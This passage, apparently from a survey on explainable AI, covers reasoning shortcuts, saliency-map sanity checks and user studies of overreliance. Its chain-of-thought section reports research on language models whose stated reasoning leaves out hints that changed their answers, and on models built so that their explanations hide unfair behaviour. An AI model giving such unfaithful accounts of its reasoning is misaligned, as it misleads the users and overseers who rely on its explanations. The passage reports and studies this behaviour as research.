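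In the driving example, "go" follows only from "no pedestrian and no red light", so the model has to predict that combination correctly. "Stop" follows from a pedestrian alone, a red light alone, or both. When any of these three combinations is present, the model can predict any of the three and still output "stop". This gives $3^3 = 27$ possible maps from true to predicted combinations, of which one is correct and 26 are shortcuts. This holds even if the training photographs include every combination and every label is right.

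The number of shortcuts depends on four things, including the rule and the training data. If the car had to respond differently to each of the three combinations, its response would reveal the concepts and there would be no shortcuts. If the only training examples of digit addition are 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5, a network could read 4 as 3, 5 as 6, 3 as 1 and 2 as 4, and still get both sums right. Adding the examples 5 + 5 = 10 and 5 + 3 = 8 forces it to read all four digits correctly.

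The other two are the network's flexibility and the loss function. A network that processes each digit separately and in the same way has far fewer possible shortcuts than one that processes both together. This restriction is natural when the digits are in separate images, but a street scene isn't divided into separate images of pedestrians and traffic lights. A loss function can rule out some shortcuts by penalising other things besides wrong answers.

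In *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026), Takemura and colleagues trace shortcuts to symmetries in the rules. If two concept values can be swapped without breaking any rule, the rules don't distinguish them. Finding no such swap doesn't prove that a task is free of shortcuts, so they also developed a procedure that checks whether the rules allow only the intended meanings. An older tool instead estimates the number of shortcuts. Developers can use either method before training a model, which helps because a trained model's accuracy doesn't reveal shortcuts.

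### Remedies and what they cost

The overview by Marconato and colleagues compares ten remedies. These five show the range:

| Remedy | What it requires | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Label the concepts | People to mark concepts in many images | May need labels for every combination |
| Add rules | An expert who knows which rule would separate the concepts | Impossible where the rules are fixed, as in arithmetic |
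| Train on another task as well | Labels for that task | The second task may leave some shortcuts |
| Supply typical examples | A few labelled images per concept | Assumes that the concepts form separate clusters |
| Reconstruct the image from the concepts | No labels | Can miss a consistent swap |

For driving, Marconato and colleagues suggest adding the rule that a red light and a green light never occur together. A model that calls pedestrians red lights would break this rule whenever a pedestrian appears beside a green light. The rule only helps if the training data include such scenes. It may also be false for a photograph of a junction with several sets of lights, so an expert who tries to remove a shortcut could introduce a mistake.

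Shortcuts are easy to overlook. Requiring a model to predict the product of the digits as well as the sum does not remove every shortcut from the two original digit examples, although Marconato and colleagues write that it does. A model that reads 4 as 5 and 5 as 4 still gets the correct sum, 9, and product, 20, and one that swaps 3 and 2 still gets 5 and 6. Addition and multiplication both ignore the order of the numbers, so the combined task has the kind of symmetry that Takemura and colleagues warn about.

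Labelling every concept removes much of the ambiguity, but it also requires much of the labelling effort that the rules were meant to avoid. *Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts* (Marconato and Teso, 2023) discusses the limitations of both labels and reconstruction. Andolfi and Giunchiglia (2025) reduce the number of labels by using *prototypes*. Each prototype is the average of the network's internal representations of a few labelled examples of a concept, and the model classifies a new image by its closest prototype. They report very good results with minimal labelling, even on benchmarks designed to produce shortcuts.

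According to the overview, labels, prototypes and three other remedies each removed all the shortcuts in digit addition. Labels, prototypes and two other remedies were tested on a set of dashcam images, but none removed all the shortcuts there. The overview still describes finding an effective remedy without a high labelling cost as an open problem.

Takemura and Inoue (2026), in *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems*, try to reduce shortcuts by designing a logic layer that encodes rules and constraints in a single matrix. Their experiments confirm that the way a system connects its rules to its network strongly affects how well it avoids shortcuts. The count shows that shortcuts exist whatever the layer's design, but a model may still be more likely to learn the intended concepts with one design than with another.

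Developers can also try to identify which of a model's concepts are doubtful by training several copies and comparing them. If some copies report a red light where others report a pedestrian, the training data don't determine what the concepts mean, and the system can warn its user. This method needs no concept labels, and it supports warranted trust because a passenger learns which reasons not to rely on. Agreement between copies is weaker evidence that the concepts are reliable, since all the copies may have learned the same shortcut.

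### Proofs as guidance for a prover

People also express knowledge as arguments, and a mathematician's written proof contains ideas that an automated prover would take a long time to find. Jiang, Welleck and colleagues (2022), in *Draft, Sketch, and Prove*, which Jamnik co-wrote, use such proofs to guide a prover. Their method has three stages:

1. A person or a language model writes an informal proof, the draft.
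2. A language model turns it into a sketch, a list of intermediate claims in a formal language without their proofs.
3. An automated prover tries to prove each claim, and the proof assistant Isabelle checks the result.

One of their examples is that $10a \le 28a^2 + 1$ for every real number $a$. The informal proof starts from the fact that a square is never negative:

$$0 \le 28\left(a - \tfrac{5}{28}\right)^2 = 28a^2 - 10a + \tfrac{25}{28}.$$

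Since 25/28 is less than 1, it follows that $0 \le 28a^2 - 10a + 1$, which is the result. The sketch states each of these steps as a separate claim, so the prover has to justify only small steps and doesn't have to find the useful square itself.

Jiang and colleagues tested the method on 244 problems at the level of high-school competitions:

| Method | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Prover alone | 20.9% |
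| Sketches without an informal proof | 34.0% |
| Sketches from proofs by a language model | 38.9% |
| Sketches from human proofs | 39.3% |

Most of the near doubling in success rate usually credited to human proofs came from sketches that the language model wrote with no informal proof to follow. The human proofs added 5.3 percentage points, or 13 problems, and the best model's proofs did almost as well. With 200 attempts per problem on a larger set of 488, model-written proofs led to 209 solutions and human ones to 203. The method still used human knowledge, in the form of 20 example sketches that the researchers had prepared by hand.

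The models in these experiments date from 2022, so the scores are weak evidence of what provers can do now. *Draft-and-Prune* (2026) describes two later directions. TheoremLlama trains a language model to write complete proofs in the formal language Lean. Draft-and-Prune itself handles logic questions that have a definite answer by drafting several formal versions of a question, discarding some with the help of a solver, and combining the answers from the rest. In this line of work, models increasingly write the guidance, while people contribute the problem and the logic that checks the answer.

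### Wrong and disputed knowledge

Wrong guidance does little harm to a prover. Jiang and colleagues examined 50 model-written drafts that had led to valid formal proofs and found 21 flawed, of which 16 contained a clear mistake and five were nonsense that only restated the conclusion. In 13 of the 21 cases the system made little use of the draft, and in the other eight the language model corrected or skipped the bad steps when it wrote the sketch. A bad draft can waste time, but Isabelle will still reject an invalid proof.

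Isabelle does not check whether the formal statement means what its author intended, so a prover can give a valid proof of the wrong theorem. Jiang and colleagues found numerous errors in the benchmark's problems and published corrections, but ran their own tests on the original statements to allow a fair comparison with earlier work.

A network with a logic layer lacks even the protection that Isabelle provides, because the layer enforces whatever rule it receives. Suppose an expert enters "stop if there is a pedestrian, and otherwise go" and forgets red lights. Some training photographs labelled "stop" show a red light and an empty road. Under this rule, the model can only get these right by reporting a pedestrian who isn't there, so it learns to report pedestrians at red lights. Its stop-or-go answers look excellent, but the faulty rule has given it a faulty concept of a pedestrian.

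A penalty is less strict, since training can leave a small penalty in place to fit the labels. Developers then have to decide how much weight to give the rule, and so how far to trust the expert. In inductive logic programming, the examples can expose an error. If the pharmacist had listed paracetamol as an anti-inflammatory, the rule about risky pairs would wrongly cover heparin with paracetamol, and the program would have to reject the rule because that pair is a negative example. Without that example, the program would learn a false warning.

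The benchmarks offer almost no evidence on how often such errors occur or how much damage they do, because their rules are true by definition. For example, a picture has one label, a path must be connected, and 4 + 5 is 9. Marconato and colleagues' theory also assumes that the rules are complete and correct. Medical guidelines are incomplete and contain errors, and experts disagree about them.

DeepProbLog can represent a disagreement between experts because its programs can include probabilities that training adjusts. Manhaeve and colleagues tested this training with a game in which the system had to learn how often a coin came up heads and which balls were in two urns, while also learning to recognise the coin and the colours. After training on 256 games, it predicted all 64 test games correctly. If two dermatologists disagree about whether an itchy mole needs a biopsy, a programmer could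 give the rule a probability of 0.5 and let past cases change it. Laboratory results could show which dermatologist is right. If the records contain only what earlier doctors decided, the probability will move towards the more common opinion, whether or not it is correct.

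## Tests of whether an explanation is true of the system

An explanation can be convincing but false, as when a driving model stops for a pedestrian but its explanation cites a red light. People can't see what happened inside the network, so they judge an explanation by whether it would be a good reason. Researchers therefore test explanations by interfering with the system and checking whether the explanation and the answer change as they should.

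### Randomising the network

Heat maps look convincing partly because they trace the object in the photograph. An edge detector, a simple program that marks sharp changes in brightness, does this too without a trained network. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) showed in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that an edge detector's output looks strikingly similar to some popular heat maps.

To find out which explanation maps depend on the network, researchers took a network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They replaced its weights with random numbers in 17 stages, starting from the output end, and compared the maps before and after. A map that explains what the network has learned should change once all the weights are random.

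Maps of plain derivatives and Grad-CAM maps changed when parts of the network were randomized. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative values as it computes derivatives, produced the same maps however much of the network was random. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies Grad-CAM maps by those of guided backpropagation, failed in the same way.

Some other methods, such as integrated gradients, roughly multiply each pixel's brightness by a derivative. A small example with invented weights shows why this can mislead. In a linear model the derivatives are simply the weights:

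| | Black pixel | Black pixel | White pixel | White pixel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Trained weight | 0.9 | −0.4 | 0.7 | −0.6 |
| Brightness × trained weight | 0 | 0 | 0.7 | −0.6 |
| Random weight | −0.3 | 0.8 | −0.5 | 0.9 |
| Brightness × random weight | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | 0.9 |

Both products are zero for the black pixels, so a map that ignores the signs shows the white shape whether or not the model has learned anything. The same happened with real photographs, where the outline of a bird stayed visible after several stages of randomisation, although the correlation between the signed maps fell to zero almost at once.

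Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on images with shuffled labels. Such a network can only memorise its training images. It reached over 95% accuracy on them but did no better than guessing on new ones. Guided backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit, as if the shape of the digit had mattered. Adebayo and colleagues compare this to assigning diagnoses to CT scans at random. If the explanation is the same for a network trained on random diagnoses as for one trained on the real ones, it could not have been about the link between the scan and the disease.

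Whether a method passes can depend on the test images. If a photograph contains only a bird, a good map and a bad one will both highlight the bird. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used pictures with several objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided backpropagation highlighted the right object in these pictures and passed, as did plain derivatives. Researchers still use the original test. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied it to a newer type of image model, whose maps changed greatly when its weights were randomized.

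Passing the test shows only that the map depends on the network; the map may still highlight the wrong pixels.

### Removing what the explanation names

If a network relies on the pixels that a heat map highlights, removing them should make its answers worse. One test is to cover those pixels with grey and measure how far accuracy falls. However, a photograph full of grey squares is unlike anything in the training data, so accuracy may fall whichever pixels are covered.

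Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, solved this problem by training new networks on the altered images. They first tested this on artificial data with 16 inputs, only four of which were informative. They used the worst possible ranking, which put the 12 useless inputs first. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly as they removed inputs in that order, so the ranking looked good. When they retrained, accuracy didn't fall until all the useless inputs were gone.

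They then ranked the pixels of every ImageNet photograph by each method, replaced the top 90% with the average colour, and trained five new networks per method. The original network was right on 76.7% of intact photographs. A lower figure in the last column means that the method found more of the pixels that matter:

| How the pixels were ranked | Does the map change when the network is random? | Accuracy after removal and retraining |
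|---|---|---|
| At random | No | 63.5% |
| Edge detector | No | 65.9% |
| Plain derivatives | Yes | 66.8% |
| Integrated gradients | Signs change, outline remains | 68.2% |
| Guided backpropagation | No | 70.4% |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | | 11.1% |
| VarGrad | | 10.4% |

Removing random pixels destroyed more useful information than removing the pixels that the three standard methods ranked highest. The methods in the last two rows repeat the derivative calculation on 15 noisy copies of the image, then average the squares or take the variance. They did far better, and Hooker and colleagues could not fully explain why. Without retraining, removing 90% of the pixels at random cut accuracy to 0.5%, so almost any ranking would have looked successful.

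Plain derivatives therefore pass the randomisation test but fail this one, probably because a derivative describes a tiny change to one pixel, while neighbouring pixels in a photograph carry much the same information. The retrained networks may also use pixels that the original network ignored, so the test measures what the images contain as well as what the original network used. The blank areas might also trace the shape of the object, which would help a retrained network.

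When *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) repeated the experiment on CIFAR-10's small photographs, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation again did badly. Accuracy stayed at its original level until 70% of the pixels they ranked highest were removed. Grad-CAM was among the best methods and has therefore done well in both tests. Yet in one of Friedrich and colleagues' decoy images, it failed to highlight a patch that the network clearly depended on, so a method that does well on average can still be wrong about an individual image.

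### The stated reasoning of language models

A language model can explain itself in words. Many models write out a *chain of thought*, a series of reasoning steps, before they answer. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) reports that researchers came to trust this text because it looks like reasoning and because models that write out their steps get more answers right. In 2023, researchers cut chains short or inserted errors into them, and the answers often stayed the same.

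*Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) tests 16 models on judging the sentiment of a text and solving school mathematics problems, deleting one sentence of reasoning at a time and checking whether the answer changes. For general-purpose models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus, deleting a sentence changed the answer less than 18% of the time, and the paper calls their reasoning "decorative". Two models with a different kind of training for reasoning, o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1, depended much more on individual sentences. But with Grok-4's reasoning mode on, deleting a sentence changed the answer only 1.4% of the time on the sentiment task, less often than with the mode off.

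"Decorative" is too harsh a word for some of these cases. A doctor who lists five signs of melanoma would make the same diagnosis without one of them, but all five may be among her real reasons. The test is more informative for a calculation in which each step depends on the one before, although a model may still be able to reconstruct the missing step.

Adding a known influence to the input gives a clearer result, because the experimenter knows one thing the explanation should mention. Suppose a model calls a mole benign, then changes its answer to malignant when the experimenter adds "the consultant suspects melanoma" to the patient's notes. If the model gives only the mole's border and colour as its reasons, its explanation omits the sentence that changed its answer.

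Chen and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic used this design in 2025, adding hints to questions. According to *Lie to Me* (2026), they found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of the cases where it used one, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. *Lie to Me* also reports its own tests, which found rates from 39.7% to 89.9% across newer models whose weights are public.

The rates are weak evidence that models have become more honest, because they depend heavily on how researchers decide what counts as a mention. *Lie to Me* reports an overall rate of 82.6% with one automatic method and 69.7% with another, which used a language model as the judge. For hints that appealed to someone's authority or opinion, the two methods differed by 43 percentage points. A model can write "the professor thinks it is B" without saying that this decided its answer, and the methods may treat such sentences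 differently.

Where the model mentions the hint also matters. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, tested 12 reasoning models with public weights on multiple-choice questions with misleading hints. These models write a long working text first and then a separate answer for the user. Young looked for words related to the hint in the 10,506 cases in which a model had chosen the hinted wrong answer:

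| Where the hint-related words appeared | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Only in the working text | 55.4% |
| In neither text | 11.8% |
| In the answer, with or without the working text | 32.8% |

Someone who reads only the answer would miss the influence in about two-thirds of these cases. The share with a mention only in the working text ranged from 19.6% for Qwen3.5-27B to 94.7% for Step-3.5-Flash. Young counted keywords, so in some of the cases with a mention, the model may not admit the influence.

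*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint, because a hint can influence the answer by changing the written steps. In one of its examples, the model reinterprets an "electrical path" as a physical path that must stay clear, which leads it to the hinted answer. These steps do produce the answer, and a reader can find the faulty step.

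This is a fair point about the word "faithful", but it doesn't help a doctor much. If the consultant's opinion made the model describe a regular border as irregular, the doctor may notice the mistake. She still won't know that the model would have described the border differently without the opinion, and she may count the model's answer as independent support for the consultant. Stated reasoning can correctly describe how an answer followed from certain steps and still leave out why the model chose those steps.

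All these tests are designed to catch accidental failures. Jamnik's group and others have shown that developers can also build models whose explanations hide unfair behaviour. A hospital buying a diagnostic program therefore has reason to test it for bias directly rather than accept the vendor's explanations as proof of fairness.

### Results that a computer can check

Sometimes a result can be checked directly, so nobody has to trust the system or its explanation. A proof that Lean, a proof assistant, accepts supports its theorem even if no mathematician finds it intuitive. The reader has to trust Lean and the formal statement of the theorem, but not the professor or language model that wrote the proof.

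On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts that an unreleased model wrote during an evaluation with roughly 4,000 problems, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. Many had Lean proofs, and OpenAI warned that some of the results without them could contain errors. It withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a wrong sign, and revised 14 others, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). The mathematician Alex Townsend said OpenAI should have announced the verified manuscripts first. In August, OpenAI had released ten results, all with complete Lean proofs, according to Quartz (2026).

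By late November, only about 42% of the main results had a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Andrew Sutherland of MIT expected most of the manuscripts to be right or repairable but some to contain errors, possibly serious ones. Another mathematician, Melissa Lee, wrote that a colleague could not understand the manuscript on one of the colleague's favourite problems. A Lean proof would show that the theorem in that manuscript is true even though the specialist learned little from it, but without one the specialist has neither an explanation nor a check.

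Lean, like Isabelle, can accept a valid proof of the wrong theorem. Lean's subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 3 − 5 is 0. Someone with ordinary subtraction in mind could therefore prove that $a - b$ is never negative for natural numbers $a$ and $b$, even though the claim she meant is false. People still have to read the formal statement, but it is usually much shorter than the proof.

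A written proof that accompanies a Lean proof also needs to be checked separately. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave GPT-6 Astra a wrong proof of a true theorem, that $p(x) = x^3 - x^2 - x + 1$ is never negative when $x \ge -1$, and asked it to write the argument in Lean. The wrong proof factorised $p(x)$ as $(x-1)(x+1)^2$, which gives −1 at $x = 0$, where $p$ is 1. The model instead used the correct factorisation, $(x-1)^2(x+1)$, and Lean accepted its proof. This confirmed the theorem, but the written proof was still wrong.

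Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids. In one step, the written paper claims a bound that needs four extra derivatives of a function, while the closest Lean result needs five. In another, the Lean proof reaches a different bound by a different argument. They don't claim that the written proof is wrong. They attribute the mismatches to the translation process, in which the program revises the formal proof until Lean accepts it and is not rewarded for staying close to the original. OpenAI replied that its models may have found two distinct proofs, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026).

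The written paper thus explains the formal proof, and it can be unfaithful to that proof just as a heat map can be to a network. A mathematician can ignore any mismatch if she only wants to use the theorem, but she has to check for herself any step she wants to reuse in her own work.

### What explanations can be faithful to

Several explanations described earlier don't need tests like those for heat maps, because the way they are built guarantees that they are true of something. What they are true of varies:

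| Explanation | What it is true of | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Step-wise explanation of a solver's answer | The constraints somebody entered | How the solver searched, and whether the constraints are right |
| Prose from Ganesalingam and Gowers's prover | The prover's own steps | Whether readers understand them |
| Diagram built by structure transfer | The original statement, if the schemas are true | How the reader interprets the diagram |
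| Glass-Box's account of what would change a loan decision | The decision tree's prediction | Whether the change would make the applicant repay |
| Graph of arguments | The procedure that drew the conclusion | Why the language model produced those arguments |
| Concepts passed on only as yes or no | The step from concepts to answer | How the network read the concepts from the image |
| Logic layer over a network | The step from facts to answer | Whether the facts mean what their names suggest |
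| Map of plain derivatives | The effect of a tiny change to each pixel | The effect of larger changes |

These guarantees assume that the software works as designed and that no language model rewords the result. Concept values between 0 and 1 are not on the list because of leakage. A language model's stated reasoning has no guarantee, because the usual training doesn't require the text to match the process that produced the answer.

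For photographs, the guarantees don't cover the step that most needs explaining, which is how the network gets from the image to a feature such as "irregular border". A program can prove that "malignant" follows from "irregular border", but it still takes experiments to find out whether the network output "irregular border" because of the border or because of a ruler beside the mole.

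## Experiments on what explanations do to trust and decisions

Even a faithful explanation helps only if people use it to reject wrong answers, and the arguments for explainability and intuitiveness assume that they do. Most experiments that test this assumption use one-way explanations, which people can read but not question or correct.

### Learning from a machine's rules

In 1988 the computer scientist Donald Michie proposed a standard for learning programs that he called ultra-strong machine learning. To meet it, a program must be able to teach a person what it has learned, and that person must then do better than someone who has only studied the data. Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues (2018) claim the first demonstration of it in *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning*.

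In one experiment, researchers disguised the relation "is a grandparent of" as a chemistry problem, with two-letter codes in place of people's names. Of 43 cognitive science students, 22 first tried to work out the rule from examples. Only one succeeded, and the others scored an average of 1.76 out of 7 when they applied their ideas to new cases. They then read the rules that an inductive logic program had learned, and their average rose to 5.24. The other 21 students had the rules from the start and scored 4.33, so practice on the first test can't explain most of the improvement. But the low first score may exaggerate the gain. Five of the seven questions had yes-or-no answers, so guessing would have earned about 2.5 points, but many students probably answered "don't know" instead.

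The students could therefore use a rule they could not have found themselves. But the rule was correct and they only had to apply it, whereas a doctor also needs to notice when a rule is wrong. The students also had a good background in logic and could read the rules' programming language.

In an earlier experiment, 78 students understood family relations better from rules that used the words "mother" and "father" than from the same rules with "q1" and "q2". This supports building models from concepts with meaningful names. Adding a helper concept, "parent", cut the definition of a great-grandparent from eight rules to three, but there was only weak evidence that it helped ($p = 0.09$), and only for students who had meaningless names and no prompt to think about what the rules meant.

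In *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*, Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2020) found that showing people correct rules can also make them perform worse. They used explanations from a learning program to teach people to win at noughts and crosses. Three trials showed no consistent effect, which they attributed partly to adults already knowing the game. They then disguised the game as the Island Game, in which players capture territories and win by holding a whole island or three territories with the same resource.

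The program's strategy depends on pairs. A pair is two of the three places in a winning line, with the third still free. The program had learned these rules:

- To win in one move, complete a line.
- To win in two moves, make a move that gives you two pairs and leaves your opponent with none, because your opponent can block only one of them.
- To win in three moves, make one pair, so that your opponent has to block it, and choose it so that you can then use the two-move rule.

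All participants practised on nine positions and saw the right answers, and some also saw explanations based on the rules. The main comparison involved 58 people recruited online, half of whom saw explanations. The explanations made no difference on one-move wins and improved performance on two-move wins ($p = 0.028$), but people did worse on three-move wins after reading them ($p = 0.005$).

Ai and colleagues propose two conditions to account for this. An explanation is harmful if the rule is too complex for people to learn. They picture a learner as searching through all the strategies that could be built from a few basic notions. If there are $m$ patterns for a clause, $p$ notions and at most $j$ conditions in each clause, the number of possible strategies with $n$ clauses is

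$$m^n p^{(1+j)n}.$$

In the Island Game, $m = 4$, $p = 2$ and $j = 2$, so each extra clause multiplies the number of possible strategies by 32. There are 1,024 strategies with two clauses, about a million with four and about 34 billion with seven, the length of the three-move rule. The online participants could describe about two clauses in their own words, and a small group of students could describe about four. People who learn only part of a long rule may play worse than if they used their own judgement.

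The other condition is that applying the rule takes less mental effort than solving the problem from scratch. Otherwise the explanation doesn't help, though it doesn't necessarily do harm. The two-move rule saves effort because counting pairs is easier than imagining every reply. Players who follow the one-move rule only do what they would have done anyway.

These conditions are plausible, but the experiment doesn't test them independently, because Ai and colleagues estimated the limits of two and four clauses from the same results the limits are supposed to explain. *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching* (2022) still presents both as conjectures. The comparison also excluded 32 of the 90 online participants, mostly because their first scores were unusually high or low. Even so, the result suggests that a true explanation can be worse than no explanation.

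### Seeing inside a model

Rudin's advice to use simple, transparent models suggests that people will catch more mistakes if they can see how a model works. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested this in four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's help.

In the first experiment, the researchers randomly assigned 1,250 participants to five groups. One group had no model. The others had a model that used either two or eight features of each apartment, and saw either how much each feature added to the price or only the result. The researchers chose apartments for which both models gave the same rounded price, with one exception, so nearly all differences between the groups came from how the model was presented.

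People who could see how the two-feature model worked were the best at guessing its predictions. But they followed those predictions no more closely than people who saw only the eight-feature model's results, although nearly everyone would have done better on ordinary apartments by following the model exactly.

The researchers also included an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, so it priced the apartment much too high. People who could see the amount added per bathroom corrected the price less than people who couldn't. The same thing happened in a second experiment, with 750 new participants and prices closer to the American average.

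The likely reason is that the numbers distracted people from the apartment itself. In the third experiment, participants estimated every price before they saw the model, and those who then saw its workings corrected its mistakes better than in the earlier experiments. In the fourth, some participants saw a note that the apartment was unusual, and for them the disadvantage of seeing the model's workings almost disappeared. A short warning about an unusual case may therefore be more useful than a full view of the model.

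The third experiment also measured how far the model changed people's minds, using the *weight of advice*:

$$\frac{|u_2-u_1|}{|m-u_1|},$$

where $u_1$ is a person's first estimate, $m$ the model's prediction and $u_2$ the final estimate. Someone who moves from $1.0 million to $1.2 million after seeing a prediction of $1.4 million has a weight of 0.5. This separates people who changed their minds from people who already agreed with the model. Again, there was no meaningful difference between the simple, visible model and the complex, hidden one.

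People's reports did not always match their behavior. In the first experiment, participants were 0.25 points more confident on a five-point scale in the simple, visible model than in the other, but they followed both equally closely. Judging by a questionnaire alone, transparency would have seemed to increase reliance.

### More agreement, right or wrong

Many earlier studies had reported that explanations improve people's decisions. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) noticed that the AI in these studies was much more accurate than the people, so anything that made people agree with it more often would have improved their decisions.

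The joint-accuracy formula shows how large this effect can be. For someone who accepts right and wrong answers at the same rate $r$, it becomes $h + r(a-h)$, where $h$ is the person's accuracy and $a$ the AI's. The last column below uses this to calculate the gain from accepting 10 percentage points more of the AI's answers indiscriminately. The first three rows are earlier studies that Bansal and colleagues collected, and the last is one of their own tasks:

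| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with an AI that explains | Gain from indiscriminate acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake reviews | 51% | 87% | 75% | 3.6 points |
| Judging nutrition | 46% | 75% | 74% | 2.9 points |
| Predicting income | 65% | 75% | 73% | 1.0 point |
| Judging beer reviews | 82% | 84% | 88% | 0.2 points |

In the earlier studies, people with explanations did better than people alone but worse than the AI alone.

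Bansal and colleagues chose cases where the AI was about as accurate as people. Their 1,626 online participants decided whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or answered logic questions from the American law school admission test. Some saw the AI's answer and its confidence. Others also saw an explanation, such as highlighted words in a review or a written argument for an answer to a logic question.

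People who saw the AI's answer and its confidence were more accurate than people alone or the AI alone, reaching 89% on the beer reviews. Adding explanations didn't significantly improve their accuracy on any task. On the beer reviews and logic questions, explaining the AI's chosen answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, so the effects roughly cancelled out. The lack of improvement can't be due only to poor explanations, because a human expert's explanations didn't significantly improve accuracy on the beer reviews either.

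The book reviews were an exception, because explaining the AI's answer there raised accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong. Most of the AI's mistakes on these reviews were easy for people to spot, and Bansal and colleagues suggest that seeing obvious mistakes taught participants to rely on the AI less. If so, the effect of an explanation depends partly on whether people can already spot the AI's mistakes easily.

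They also tried a design that explained only the AI's answer when the AI was confident, but added the case for the alternative when it was not. People agreed with uncertain answers less often but were not significantly more accurate. Someone who doubts the AI's answer still has to find the right one. Participants still liked the expert-written version. On the beer reviews, 70% of those who saw it called the AI's help useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only the AI's answer and confidence.

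### The effort of checking

These results may occur because people form a general opinion of an AI and then stop examining its individual explanations. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tried to prevent this by making people think first. Their 199 online participants looked at pictures of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. A simulated AI suggested replacements and explained how much carbohydrate each would save and how similar it would taste.

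Some participants saw the advice and explanation immediately. Others had to click a button to see them, make their own choice first, or wait 30 seconds. These three designs significantly reduced overreliance compared with showing both immediately, but people still followed some wrong advice in cases where they would have done better alone.

The more a design reduced overreliance, the less participants trusted and liked it. A hospital that chose the design its doctors said they trusted most would therefore probably choose badly. The designs also helped people who enjoy hard thinking more than people who don't.

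Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, point out that making people think first also led them to accept fewer of the AI's correct answers. They propose a different remedy, based on the idea that people weigh the effort of checking against its benefits. In many earlier experiments, reading the explanation took about as much effort as doing the task, so people had little reason to read it carefully.

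As an invented example, suppose a program is wrong in one case out of five, and each mistake later takes up 30 minutes of the doctor's time. If she accepts every answer, she loses an average of 6 minutes per case. Accepting therefore saves time if assessing a mole herself takes 10 minutes and checking the explanation takes 9. If the explanation lets her check the answer in 2 minutes, checking is better, provided that it catches the mistakes. If she can assess the mole herself in 1 minute, she doesn't need the explanation. If each mistake takes up an hour, she loses 12 minutes per case by accepting every answer, so even the 9-minute check is worthwhile.

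Vasconcelos and colleagues tested these predictions in five studies with 731 participants, who looked for the exit of a maze with a simulated AI's help. In easy mazes, explanations did not change overreliance. In harder ones, people who saw explanations relied less on the AI's wrong answers than people who saw only its answers. The reduction was larger when the explanations were easier to understand, and overreliance also fell when the researchers paid more for right answers. In the last study, people put a higher monetary value on explanations that were easy to understand or that came with harder mazes.

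This is the best experimental support for the argument that an intuitive explanation leads people to check more, but maze solutions are unusually easy to check. Anyone can follow a proposed route and see whether it runs into a wall. A ward manager can similarly check each step of a solver's explanation against a rule. But a doctor who reads "malignant, because the border is irregular" can quickly check the border without learning whether the mole is malignant.

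Written explanations from language models are often hard to check because the reader has to look up the facts. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Vaughan and colleagues report an experiment in which 308 people answered factual questions with a language model's help. Explanations made people rely more on the model's answers, both right and wrong. People relied less on wrong answers when the model gave sources or when its explanation contradicted itself. Both reductions in reliance fit the account based on effort, since sources give people somewhere to check the facts and they can spot a contradiction without looking anything up.

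### Clinicians and explained advice

Clinicians know far more about their cases than online participants do, so they might be better at recognising bad reasons. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*. They gave 457 American hospital clinicians written cases of acute respiratory failure, together with chest X-rays, and asked for the cause. Without AI, the clinicians were right 73% of the time. Some of the advice came from a model that the researchers had deliberately biased. These are the changes in accuracy, in percentage points:

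| Source of advice | Prediction only | Prediction with heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

Expertise did not protect clinicians from the biased model's bad advice. They lost 11 points, and the heat maps recovered only about 2 of them, a difference that could be due to chance. An explanation in words might have worked better than one that only shows the areas that influenced the model's output.

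A smaller study had a similar result for ordinary advice. According to *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a review of the field, 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans and were right 82.5% of the time without AI, 87.7% with its predictions and 88.5% when heat maps were added. The improvement from adding heat maps was only about 7 of 875 readings and was not statistically significant.

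Some medical experiments can't detect overreliance. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* describes an experiment in which all of the AI's advice was correct, so a clinician who agreed with all of it would have received a perfect score. The paper acknowledges this limitation.

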